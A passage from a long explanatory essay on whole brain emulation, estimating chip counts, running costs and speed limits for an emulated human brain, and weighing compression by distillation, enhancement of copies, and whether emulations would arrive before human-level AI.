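| After moderate pruning | 2 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| After aggressive pruning | 1 | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The memo rounds the last three rows down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 chips. Its central estimate of $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, therefore depends on 16-bit numbers, pruning and generous rounding.

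Pruning means deleting the weakest synapses. Synaptic strengths are very uneven, so a small share of strong synapses may do much of the brain's computation, and the memo discusses deleting between 50 and 90 per cent of all synapses. Reducing 3.5 petabytes to 2 requires deleting about 43 per cent. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. It seems especially risky for a copy of a particular person, since the memory of the woman's phone number might depend partly on weak synapses, and new learning often has to start with them.

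The 16-bit numbers are a smaller risk, but they could cause the kind of update error that builds up over years. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so if a synapse has a strength of 100 and a moment's learning should add 0.01, the computer will round the change away. Keeping the learning variables at full precision would avoid this, but would raise the total to about 4.5 petabytes, which would require 56,000 chips and cost about $112,000 an hour.

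El Capitan offers a rough check on these figures. It has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, in theory just enough to hold the unpruned model. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to roughly $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff. The memo's estimate of the scale of the hardware is therefore probably right, although owning the machine might cost less than renting chips.

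### What the bill includes

Copying an emulation avoids the cost of another scan, but each copy costs as much to run as the original. Each also needs its own memory, because its synapses will change differently from the original's. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that capacity could run 20 emulations.

Running an emulation slowly, as Hanson's retired ones would, doesn't directly save money either. An emulation running at a hundredth of human speed takes up as much memory as one at full speed. To save money, its operators would have to make it take turns with others, each running briefly at full speed and then going back into storage.

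Storing an emulation would cost much less than running it. At the price used in the memo's appendix, $20 per terabyte per month, storing a paused emulation of 2 petabytes would cost $40,000 a month, the same as running it for an hour. Keeping the few backups that the remedies for fatigue and inflexibility require would add little to the total cost.

Simulating a body and its surroundings would also add little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates of about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a full set of muscles, up to 1.6 × 10¹³ for the sound in a small room, and up to about 10¹⁵ for convincing vision. Together these are less than half a per cent of the event-driven estimate for the brain. Smell and taste are harder to estimate, because nobody has settled which molecules to simulate.

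Emulations may not become cheaper as quickly as chips become faster. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips can read their memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over a decade, these rates make processing about 240 times faster, but memory access only 10 times faster and connections only 5 times faster. Memory size has also lagged. El Capitan has about 42,000 times the processing speed that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

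All these prices are for running the full biological model, and a smaller network trained to imitate an emulation might cost far less.

### What people have actually run

A simulation's real-time factor is the number of seconds of brain activity it simulates per second of clock time, so a factor of 1 is human speed. The table lists four early simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, plus the human-scale run from the start of this discussion.

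| Year | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 16 with 4,500 compartments, and 244,000 others that supply their input | not given | 1/4,500 |
| 2005 | 100 billion, simple | 1,000 trillion | about 1/4,000,000 |
| 2006 | 22 million with six compartments | 11 billion | about 1/5,900 |
| 2007 | 8 million, simple, with a learning rule | 50 billion | 1/10 |
| 2022–24 | 86 billion point neurons | 47.8 trillion | 1/65 to 1/120 |

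Lu, Du and colleagues described the last of these in a 2022 preprint, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, and published it in a journal in 2024. They used 14,012 graphics processors. In the preprint, each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired an average of seven times a second. The memo gives about 120 seconds. A busier network has more spikes to deliver and would run more slowly, which could explain the difference.

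*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a model of the same size and type, confirms that the limits on such simulations are the amount of memory and the speed at which data can move within and between chips, not calculation.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest simulation of 2026, with 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 of the separate computers, or nodes, that make up LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The main stage took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't report how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so readers can't calculate a real-time factor from it.

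To build CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons each region should have and how likely regions were to connect. They drew the strengths and delays of the synapses at random, so the model isn't a copy of any particular person's brain. The synapses never change because Feng and colleagues left out learning, as they thought the biological evidence was too weak to set its rules for a whole brain.

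Random wiring also saves memory in a way that an emulation can't. A formula generates the synapses, so the program can recreate each one whenever a spike needs it instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of its original level. The 2005 simulation in the table used the same method on just 27 processors, and Sandberg and Bostrom called the method ill suited to emulation. No short formula describes a person's synapses, because they depend on what has happened to that person. An emulation would therefore have to store them, an expense that some of the largest simulations have avoided.

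Simulations with more detailed neurons are much smaller. In 2025, Kuriyama and colleagues used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. Feng and colleagues describe the simulation's size but don't report how its speed compared with real time.

Slow simulations don't prove that emulations must be slow. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that researchers choose the largest model their computer can hold, run it for a few seconds of brain time and accept whatever speed they get. They expected even early emulations to run close to human speed. Their point about model size is fair for small models, which researchers could speed up by making them smaller. But an emulation has to be as large as the brain it copies, so its builders can speed it up only by adding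 hardware or improving the program.

### The speed limit

Adding hardware can speed up an emulation only so far, because each step of the simulation depends on the one before. The computer has 100 microseconds to finish each 0.1-millisecond step at human speed, and 100/N microseconds at N times human speed.

The memo divides the brain among 20,000 chips, or 4.3 million neurons per chip. At 345 operations per neuron, each chip performs about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers can perform 130 trillion operations a second, so it needs about 11 microseconds for these operations.

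At 5 times human speed, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds. After the calculation, 9 microseconds remain for delivering spikes and exchanging messages with other chips, which looks feasible. At 10 times human speed, a step has only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. The memo concludes that emulations would run at up to about 5 times human speed. At that speed, an hour of the emulation's own time would cost $8,000.

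The 11-microsecond figure is optimistic because it assumes that every chip runs at its theoretical peak. The 18,432 nodes that ran CerebroSim have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, but the simulation sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or about 1 per cent of that. An emulation should do better, because neurons with several compartments keep a chip busy for longer with each piece of data. But at 10 per cent of peak, each step would take more than 110 microseconds and the emulation would be slower than a person. With 50 compartments per neuron, it would also be slower than a person even at full efficiency.

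The sum also leaves out the time chips spend fetching data. According to the memo's appendix, the chips must move about 64 bytes for each spike that arrives at a synapse. About 97 trillion synapses would remain after moderate pruning, so at one spike a second each, the chips would have to move 6.2 petabytes per second. The 20,000 chips can move 60 petabytes per second in theory, but the appendix's estimate is only 10 to 30 per cent of that when the data is scattered around the memory. At that rate, the emulation could run at one to three times human speed. If neurons fired three times a second, the range would fall to between a third of human speed and full human speed.

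Reading and writing the neurons' own data might take even longer. Suppose each compartment has four changing quantities, stored in 2 bytes each. A chip with 4.3 million five-compartment neurons would have to read and write about 340 megabytes per step. At 3 terabytes a second, this alone would take about 115 microseconds, which is too long for the emulation to run at human speed.

### Using the brain's own delays

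A chip can fetch a neuron's data less often because nerve signals take time to arrive. If no spike can reach another neuron in less than a millisecond, every spike that will reach a neuron during the next ten steps has already been fired. The chip can then fetch the neuron's data once, compute all ten steps and write the data back. That would cut the 115 microseconds per step to about 12.

The same delays also let the chips exchange data less often than the memo assumes. It requires all of them to do so before every step, but with a minimum delay of a millisecond they need to only every ten steps. At 100 times human speed, that gives them 10 microseconds between exchanges instead of 1. A message between neighbouring nodes on LineShine takes about 1.07 microseconds, so only the longer interval is practical.

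CerebroSim already exploits delays. Its messages were due 76 steps later on average, although some were due at the next step. The program sends urgent spikes first, then sends spikes that aren't needed yet when it has time to spare. It also bundles spikes, because the average message is only 357 bytes and a network link works best with packets of several thousand. Compared with a standard way of sharing data, this made the whole simulation between 59 and 262 per cent faster. A real brain has some very short connections, and an emulation would have to keep the neurons they join on the same chip.

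Builders could also use more chips. With 40,000, each would have half as many neurons, so calculation and data fetching would both take half as long. The price per hour would double, which the memo treats as too costly, but the emulation would also do twice as much in that hour. If 20,000 chips run at 3 times human speed for $40,000 an hour and 40,000 chips run at 6 times for $80,000, an hour of the emulation's own time costs about $13,000 either way. Employers could therefore get the same work done sooner at no extra cost, until communication between the chips began to slow them down.

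Feng and colleagues measured roughly where that happens in their simulator. Their whole-brain model kept 94 per cent of the ideal speed-up when they quadrupled the number of nodes to 18,432. A half-brain model did equally well up to 9,216 nodes, but at 18,432 its efficiency fell to 71 per cent, because calculation no longer took long enough to cover the time spent sending messages. Doubling the nodes had made it only about 1.5 times faster. Each node then had 2.3 million neurons, about as many as each chip would have in an emulation on 40,000 chips. Neurons with more compartments take longer to calculate and so leave more time for messages, but 40,000 chips would probably not be far from the point where extra hardware adds much less speed.

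Running a first emulation at human speed looks hard on chips like these, and reaching 5 times human speed would take very good engineering. An owner who could afford hundreds of thousands of chips might reach a few tens of times human speed.

### What a thousand times would take

Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed assumes that hardware is cheap and that the work of emulating a brain divides neatly among a huge number of parallel processors. The second assumption is reasonable, because the brain itself consists of a very large number of slow parts working at once.

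At 1,000 times human speed, each step lasts a tenth of a microsecond. An emulation would need about 2.3 million H100s working perfectly to finish the calculation in that time. The time to fetch data raises the number to between 7 million and 20 million, or between a sixth and a half of all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026.

Spending more money wouldn't remove the delay caused by distance. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to travel between two LineShine nodes, which at this speed is about a millisecond of brain time. Any signal that takes less than that in the brain would have to stay within one node. But with millions of chips, each would hold only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of neurons. A neuron has about 2,000 synapses on average, so many short connections would cross between chips.

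In an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, signals that cross the brain in a millisecond would have to arrive in a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, and signals in cables are slower, so the emulation could fit in a large building but could not be split between data centres in two different cities. At a million times human speed, the same signals would have a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres.

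Chips designed for brain emulation could help with most of these problems. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation computers to have a structure fitted to the brain's. The main change would be placing small amounts of memory right beside the circuits that use it, which would shorten the data transfers that now take up most of the time. Such chips could also be event-driven by design and deliver spikes through a network built for very short messages.

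Some chips already work this way. Zanichelli and colleagues cite IBM's TrueNorth, which in 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses per chip. Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 Hala Points for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses. Moving memory closer to the processor makes it faster to reach but doesn't reduce the amount of data to store.

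Specialised hardware also suits simple neuron models best. Between spikes, a point neuron's voltage follows a known curve, so a chip only needs to update it when a spike arrives. The ion channels of a detailed neuron change continuously, and Zanichelli and colleagues say such models are difficult to make event-driven in this way. A designer could build the ion channel equations directly into the circuits, as the makers of the Anton 3 supercomputer did for the physics of molecules. Anton 3 shows that a narrow enough problem can justify building a machine for it, though even Anton 3 can't simulate a single neuron molecule by molecule for a useful length of time.

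The makers of Anton 3 knew which equations they needed, but designers of a brain chip don't yet know whether it should handle one compartment per neuron or 500, or how many chemicals. A chip built for the wrong model could be useless for emulation, however fast it was. The first emulations will therefore probably run on hardware made for AI, at about human speed or slower. Reaching Hanson's 1,000 times human speed, if it is possible, will require chips that engineers can design only once they know what a working emulation needs.

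## Could an emulated mind be made cheaper or smarter?

Better chips would make an emulation cheaper to run, and so would compressing it into a smaller program that behaves the same way but needs less computation. Enhancing an emulation means improving how it thinks, for instance so that it can hold eight chunks of information in mind instead of four. Compression alone might cut the running cost to a hundredth and still never give the emulation an idea that the original person couldn't have had.

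### How little calculation might be enough

An emulated mind may be able to run on much less computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would let a computer perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, and these are personal judgements formed after consulting more than 30 experts. He warns that those experts may have leaned towards low figures.

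He based his favoured range on how detailed a model of the brain's mechanisms must be to perform the brain's tasks. As a rough check, he took the computing needs of artificial networks that can already do some of the visual cortex's work and scaled them up to a whole brain. He also used a limit from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's small energy supply restricts how much it can calculate.

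The event-driven emulation described earlier needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 300 times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. Most of those operations track the voltages and ion channels inside neurons, which takes about 3.45 million operations per second for each neuron. Carlsmith's figure, divided among 86 billion neurons, is about 12,000 each. A much simpler rule that produced the same spikes would be enough if thinking depends only on when neurons fire, but it would produce a different mind if the ion channels also matter in some way that nobody has noticed.

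The memory requirement could shrink too. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a brain stores about 10 terabytes and performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. A high-end graphics processor holds about 100 gigabytes and performs about 10¹² memory operations per second, so 100 of them would match a brain by either measure. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $200 an hour, compared with $40,000 for the emulation.

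Nobody knows how to write the program that would run on those 100 chips. Ten terabytes spread over 170 trillion synapses is about half a bit per synapse, too little to keep a separate record of each one, as an emulation does. Carlsmith's estimate is also for performing tasks, not for reproducing a particular person. Software that matched human abilities with 10¹⁵ operations per second might be a new mind with none of the seventy-year-old woman's memories, including her childhood phone number. His figure isn't a minimum either, because the most efficient way to do a task may be very different from the brain's.

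### Training a small network to imitate a large one

Engineers already have a general method, called distillation, for compressing programs they don't understand. To distill an emulation, they would run it in many situations, record its inputs and outputs, and train a smaller network to give the same responses. They could also train the network to match the emulation's internal activity, which carries more information than its outputs do about how it reached each response.

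Recording a year of the emulation's waking life would cost about $76 million. A year at 16 hours a day is 5,840 hours, and each hour of the emulation's own time costs about $13,000 when it runs at three times human speed. But the engineers would pay this only once, and every copy of the small network would then be cheap to run.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a more direct version, in which a large network learns to predict the activity of living brains without anyone first building an emulation. One participant suspects that a network on the scale of GPT-4 or GPT-5 could do this, but expects a shortage of good recordings. A working emulation would end that shortage, because software can record every simulated neuron at every step. Distillation is therefore more promising for reducing the computation an existing emulation needs than for avoiding the need to build one.

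The main danger is that a network trained on examples may go wrong in situations unlike any of them. Suppose the examples cover a thousand ordinary days in a doctor's surgery, and then a fire breaks out. The full emulation has the doctor's fear circuits, even if no one has ever recorded them in action. The small network might have no equivalent and carry on with the appointment. One participant in the davidad discussion contrasts human-like systems with "humanish" ones, which look and behave like people but work differently inside. Testers could look for the difference by disturbing both kinds of system in the same way, as with the fly model.

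Another option is to work one region at a time. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, an online proposal, would give each brain region its own module within a trained network of a type called an AUNN. Each module would learn to reproduce the data from its region, and together the modules would also have to reproduce measurements of the whole brain, such as the electrical rhythms that scalp electrodes record. Researchers could replace modules with realistic simulations as scans improved.

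The same idea could be used in reverse to compress a complete emulation. Engineers could replace one computationally demanding region with a trained network, check that the rest of the brain behaved as before, and move on to the next. If something went wrong, they would know which replacement had caused it.

The proposal also suggests training a general model on many brains and then scanning only the regions that distinguish one person from another. It puts the difference between two people at a few million letters of DNA and a few megabytes of personal history. The figure for personal history looks too low, since a person who takes in 10 bits a second takes in a megabyte in about nine days. Even if people retain only a small fraction of that, the general model would have to fill in whatever the scan left out, and inferences from other people's brains are least reliable for private memories.

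### Why years are harder to copy than seconds

Distillation works best over short periods. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, explains why in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, updating its own weights as it improves. A second network is trained on a million steps of this process to predict the program's moves, and then its weights are frozen. It may imitate a beginner or an expert very well. But to improve as the original did, it would have to reproduce the effects of a million weight updates without changing its own weights, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice.

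Byrnes applies this to an ordinary person called Joe. A trained imitator can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least in a way that would extend to years of work in a field missing from its training data.

Some people who replied to Byrnes think a frozen network could learn by writing notes and reading them back. He answers with a thought experiment about a language model whose training text contains no linear algebra. If someone gave it a linear algebra textbook, every sentence would explain one unfamiliar idea in terms of another. The model would have to make sense of all these ideas in a fixed number of steps each time it produced a word, and its own notes would be as unfamiliar as the textbook. A human student can learn the subject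 because her synapses change over the weeks, so she can understand page 200 by the time she reaches it.

One critic replied that further training might teach a model to write explanations that it could absorb quickly, though nobody has tested this. The critic added that much useful research needs few new concepts anyway. Another critic pointed to work from February 2026 by the company Sakana, in which one network turns past experience directly into weight changes for another network. Byrnes doesn't count this as the open-ended learning he has in mind, but it avoids the problem of frozen weights.

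Engineers could therefore give a distilled emulation its own learning method. It might learn very well, which might be enough for the woman's employer, but it would no longer learn as she would have. After ten years, the emulation might remember her childhood as she did, but everything it had become since distillation would reflect an algorithm that was never in her brain.

An employer could also let one full emulation do the learning and distil a new set of workers from it every month. If the full emulation costs $40,000 an hour and each of 1,000 small worker networks costs $200 an hour, the total is $240,000 an hour, or $240 per worker. That excludes the cost of the monthly distillation, which might be large.

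In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects such short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most emulation labour. A spur begins work in the morning and ends or retires by the evening, and many of its tasks take an hour of its own time. It needs to remember events from earlier that day, but not from last year.

A frozen emulation, which leaves out the learning rules, might suit this work without any distillation and would save some calculation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the possibility that a copy of the brain's electrical structure alone, with no learning, would be useful and fairly easy to make. If a brilliant mathematics student were scanned as she walked into an exam, her frozen copy might do well, because most of her skill came from months of practice before the scan. It could hardly found a new branch of mathematics, because it couldn't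 retain the discoveries that later ones would have to build on.

### Paying twice for the same work

Davidad's plan is to copy neurons without first working out what they compute. One critic argues that this is inefficient in two ways. Evolution had to build useful mathematical operations out of neurons, which are badly suited to some of them. An emulation then has to build neurons out of chips, which are badly suited to simulating them. Engineers who knew what the operations were could program them on the chips directly.

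As an invented example, suppose a circuit of 50 neurons does nothing except multiply two signals. An emulation uses 3.45 million operations a second for each neuron, or about 170 million for the circuit. If the rest of the brain needs a new answer every millisecond, a chip could do the same job with 1,000 multiplications a second. The emulation therefore uses about 170,000 times as many operations as the chip.

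Another participant in that debate doubts that the brain contains many such circuits. The genome seems too short to specify a different circuit for each part of the brain, and it could more easily lay out a number of large areas and leave learning to determine which connections work. In that case, there might be no short description of what a circuit does, and so nothing simpler to replace it with. The same critic adds that engineers can't simplify safely without understanding a great deal of detail. Scanning may be necessary for that understanding, but it doesn't supply it. The more engineers simplify, the closer they come to building a new AI with some features borrowed from biology.

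Defenders of copying a brain usually argue that it requires no knowledge of the brain's algorithms. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes associates this view with davidad and Hanson, but disagrees with it. He expects that if uploads ever exist, researchers will first have worked out how the brain computes.

The overhead of translating twice seems worth accepting to avoid that problem, provided that somebody can afford the first emulation. Its builders could then look for savings by replacing a circuit in the working emulation with their best guess at its function and seeing whether anything changed, which no one can do in a living brain. The double-translation argument is a strong reason to expect emulations to become cheaper once they exist, but it doesn't help anyone build the first one.

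*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes Hanson's prediction that engineers would try many ways to cut corners, "checking to see that their bot stayed sane". He thinks they would soon find several orders of magnitude of savings, after which progress would become difficult. A thousandfold saving would reduce the estimated $40,000 an hour to $40. But that estimate already includes some of the easy savings, such as ignoring synapses when no spike arrives and deleting the weakest ones.

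Emulated engineers could do much of this work themselves. The post models the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge s is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the software. The amount of hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

Growth depends on how e rises with s. If e is proportional to s, knowledge and efficiency both double at regular intervals, and extra hardware shortens the interval. If e rises faster than s, growth becomes explosive. But suppose, following Hanson's remark about diminishing returns, that each doubling of efficiency takes ten times as much accumulated research as the one before. Then e grows as s^0.3, and a project that runs ten times as long ends up only about 2.7 times as efficient. The post predicts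 an explosion if a project gains enough hardware, because emulated researchers could then far outnumber human ones. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the savings run out, which nobody has data on.

### Is the brain badly designed?

How much can still be saved also depends on how well the brain is designed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, regards the mind as a kind of tangled computer code that evolution has never tidied. Cannell quotes him at length to disagree with him. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of physics require at body temperature. Neurons are far older than general intelligence, so evolution has had much less time to improve the brain's software than its cells, and he thinks the software is less than 1 per cent efficient.

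Yudkowsky also argues from speed. A neuron can perform perhaps a hundred steps one after another each second, while a chip can perform a billion. Some problems take far fewer operations to solve in a long series of steps than all at once, so a skilled designer who could use long series should need less computation overall.

Cannell replies that the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where improving one aspect of a design makes another worse. He doesn't claim that the brain reaches the physical limit on energy, but says that calling it inefficient for that reason is like calling a car inefficient because it travels more slowly than light. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each takes 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, which Cannell thinks is too little to do the same thing reliably on any computer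 that erases information as it works. Computers that don't erase information could in theory use less, but he expects them to be slow, large or hard to build.

He also rejects the argument from speed. A graphics processor has almost 100 billion transistors, and a program that does one thing at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. This is why the most capable AI systems run on highly parallel chips.

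Much of this argument doesn't apply to a copied brain. An emulation running on 20,000 chips lacks the brain's low energy use. It also can't use a chip's ability to take long series of steps, because it follows the brain's parallel method. It does keep the brain's software, so the argument should be about how good that software is.

Cannell argues that software many orders of magnitude better than the brain's is unlikely to exist. His first reason is that evolution has tested designs for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distant branches of the animal kingdom. He also points to AI researchers, who later arrived at much the same approach by training large neural networks.

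Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. According to Cannell, it did this by using 5,000 specialised chips to play many more games than a human expert could in a lifetime. He adds that Go is so simple that a small network can predict it completely, so most of a brain would be wasted on it. Cannell's point about simple tasks supports the case for compression. If an employer wants an emulated accountant only for tax returns, a distilled network could leave out most of what she knows and might be tiny.

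Even if Cannell is right that the brain's hardware is efficient, the reasoning it supports may not be. The brain also evolved under limits that don't apply to a data centre, such as the width of the mother's pelvis and the amount of food an adult could find. A design that is hard to improve under those limits may be easy to improve without them. There was also no particular evolutionary pressure for people to be good at long proofs or arithmetic, and cheap calculators are better at arithmetic than anyone.

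Cannell doubts that human biases do much harm, and notes that they didn't stop programmers such as John Carmack from quickly getting the most out of each new generation of games hardware. But Carmack is an exceptional programmer, and games programmers can test their ideas within minutes. People's abilities vary widely even though their brains are similar in size and energy use, so an average brain, at least, can't be the best its materials allow. Cannell's evidence makes it unlikely that a simple change would make an emulation a thousand times more intelligent, but it is much less informative about whether a better arrangement of the same neurons could hold six chunks in mind.

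### Can copying lead beyond the human level?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a method extendible if it can produce a mind as intelligent as a person and then, with a little more work, a more intelligent one. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers who have trained one system can improve the learning algorithm or train the next system for longer. Chalmers points out that human reproduction isn't extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

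He thinks brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. Beyond a certain point, better emulation only makes the copy more accurate. If technicians scanned the seventy-year-old woman with a perfect microscope, they would get an exact copy of her, with the same difficulty following two conversations at once.

Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, but he thinks emulations could still help produce minds beyond the human level. Fast emulations, or large groups of them, might discover an extendible method (one that can be improved to create more intelligent systems) sooner than people would. Researchers might also learn enough from a simulated brain to build something better, or find ways to modify the emulation itself.

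He also considers the objection that human intelligence might be a local maximum, so that no small change to a mind like ours would improve it. This is a bigger problem for emulation than for other kinds of AI, because an emulation has to start from a human brain. The differences in intelligence between people suggest that most brains aren't at a local maximum. But builders would presumably scan the most capable people they could find, whose brains may be closer to one.

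Hanson is more pessimistic about modification. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that people will still understand brains poorly when emulations arrive, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond a limited set of tweaks, which might include the equivalent of a stimulant that never wears off. He allows for a thousand useful tweaks, which together could have a considerable effect, but none would give an emulation a new sense or a second stream of thought.

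### Trying changes on copies

Operators can find useful tweaks without much theory. As Sotala suggests, they can test each change on a spare copy first and keep it if it helps.

The difficulty is deciding what to change. Commenters on Byrnes's 2023 post discuss whether random changes to an upload would mostly break it. Most of the circuits in the lobster simulations failed, which suggests that they would. Small changes to a working brain should be safer. Experimenters would also have far fewer things to try if they adjusted settings for a whole type of cell or chemical, such as the overall response to dopamine, rather than individual synapses.

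Even a short list of settings becomes unmanageable if they affect each other. If each of 20 settings can go up, go down or stay the same, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Byrnes notes that the same problem restricts searches for better learning algorithms in AI. Each trial is so expensive that researchers normally adjust only a handful of settings they already understand.

Trials would also take time. Small errors in the update rules and side effects of a tweak can take months to show. At three times human speed, a trial lasting one subjective year would take four months and cost more than $100 million. At Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed, it would take about nine hours.

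Distillation wouldn't reduce the computing power these trials need. A small network that imitates someone's behaviour may not model dopamine or cell types, so it would lack the parts experimenters want to adjust. They would have to change the full emulation and then distil the result.

### Choosing and training the best copies

An employer could also raise the quality of an emulated workforce without changing how any brain works. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, whom he compares with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* applies the same idea to the engineers who improve emulations. A human project has to hire thousands of people of uneven ability, but an emulation project could run its best engineer at high speed until she had learned whatever skills she lacked, then fill the team with copies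 of her.

Employers could select among copies of the same person too. According to Hanson, they would want workers whose performance hardly varied but trainees whose performance varied a lot, because they could discard the trainees who did badly and copy those who did well. Suppose that equally trained copies of one lawyer get scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual distance from the average) of 5 points. The best of 10 copies will typically score about 8 points above the average, the best of 100 about 13, and the best of 1,000 about 16. Each extra point takes more additional copies than the last, and part of a winning score will be luck, so the employer would have to test the winner again.

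The winner's synapses store what she has learned, so a second round of training and selection could start with copies of her. Repeating this might produce an extraordinary lawyer, but she would still forget some things as she learned others, and she could still do only one demanding task at a time. If Hanson is right about inflexibility, each round would also make her harder to retrain.

Selection of this kind would be very expensive without compression. Training 100 copies for a 2,000-hour working year at $13,000 per subjective hour would cost $2.6 billion. At $200 an hour it would cost $40 million, which a large employer could recover by duplicating the best copy.

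### Tools and groups

People already exceed the limits of their brains with notebooks, calculators and search engines. Chalmers calls the combination of a brain and a sophisticated environment an "extended mind" and thinks it could achieve far more than a brain alone. An emulation could use all these tools without any change to its wiring. Writing down a long number would help an emulation as much as it helps a person, because neither would have to hold the digits in a working memory limited to about four chunks.

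But the emulation would have the same limits as everyone else in using its tools. It would type questions at about 10 bits per second and read the answers at ordinary reading speed. A very fast copy would also have to wait for its tools. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-second search would feel like a wait of about 17 minutes.

Tools also can't replace understanding. Byrnes imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database containing a thousand textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser scanner. He would need years to learn what the entries meant before he could use them. The emulated lawyer would have the same problem if her employer moved her to engineering.

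Groups of copies might communicate in ways that people can't. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states. This seems most plausible for recent copies of one person, because their wiring is nearly identical, though they would also have the least new information to share.

### Keeping the same character

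A change that improves someone's work may also alter what they are like. A tweak that helped the lawyer concentrate might make her stop noticing when her colleagues were upset. If her employer measured only how many contracts she read, it would judge the tweak a success.

Selection can change the character of a whole workforce even if nobody edits a single mind, because people who prefer leisure to work would have few copies. Hanson expects the most productive emulations to be hard-working, conscientious, agreeable and religious, to get up early, and to work perhaps 12 hours of their own day.

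Edits are riskier because their effects can add up. Suppose each of Hanson's thousand tweaks has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm that testers miss. A mind with all thousand would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one hidden fault. This assumes that the tweaks don't interact, but a thousand tweaks form almost 500,000 pairs that could.

One participant in the davidad discussion sees an advantage in starting from human minds, because people know roughly how they work and can recognise the signs when one goes seriously wrong. Any psychiatrist would recognise depression or paranoia in an emulation. The more its operators edited it, the less they could rely on experience with human minds, because a heavily altered mind might fail in a way that no human ever has.

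Sotala's example of the deluded upload shows why the emulation's own opinion would be poor evidence. An unedited copy from the same day would be a better judge, as would friends who didn't know which version they were talking to. They could probably spot a copy that became cruel or confused within a week, but a slow change in temperament would be as hard to judge as it is in an unedited copy.

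## Would emulations arrive before human-level AI?

Nobody can compress or edit an emulation until one exists. By then, engineers may already have built AI that does most jobs as well as a person, and the first emulations would have to compete with it. If emulations came first, for a while they would be the only skilled minds anyone could copy.

### The case for emulations first

An emulation project needs good scans, accurate models of cells and fast computers, and its managers could measure progress on all three. It doesn't need a theory of how the brain thinks. Designed AI seemed to need insights into intelligence that nobody had, and nobody could say how many. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation, unlike AI, might only require extending existing technology.

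Hanson's guesses also put emulations first. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he thinks emulation will be available within a century and expects human-level AI to take a long time, maybe more than a century.

One weakness in this argument is the cell models, which ideally draw on recordings from living brains. Schons reports that microscopes can now record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements a second, about 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future, so builders will have to infer what a neuron does from its shape and molecules. Nobody can do that reliably yet, and learning how seems to depend more on scientific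 discovery than on extending existing technology.

The argument also assumed that AI would need a theory of intelligence, but so far AI has advanced largely without one. Engineers train large networks without knowing in advance what computations the networks will learn, so progress has depended heavily on chips, data and money. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts annual spending on AI in the hundreds of billions of dollars and spending on emulation in the low tens of millions. AI companies can also sell imperfect products to pay for better ones, while a partial emulation is of little use to customers.

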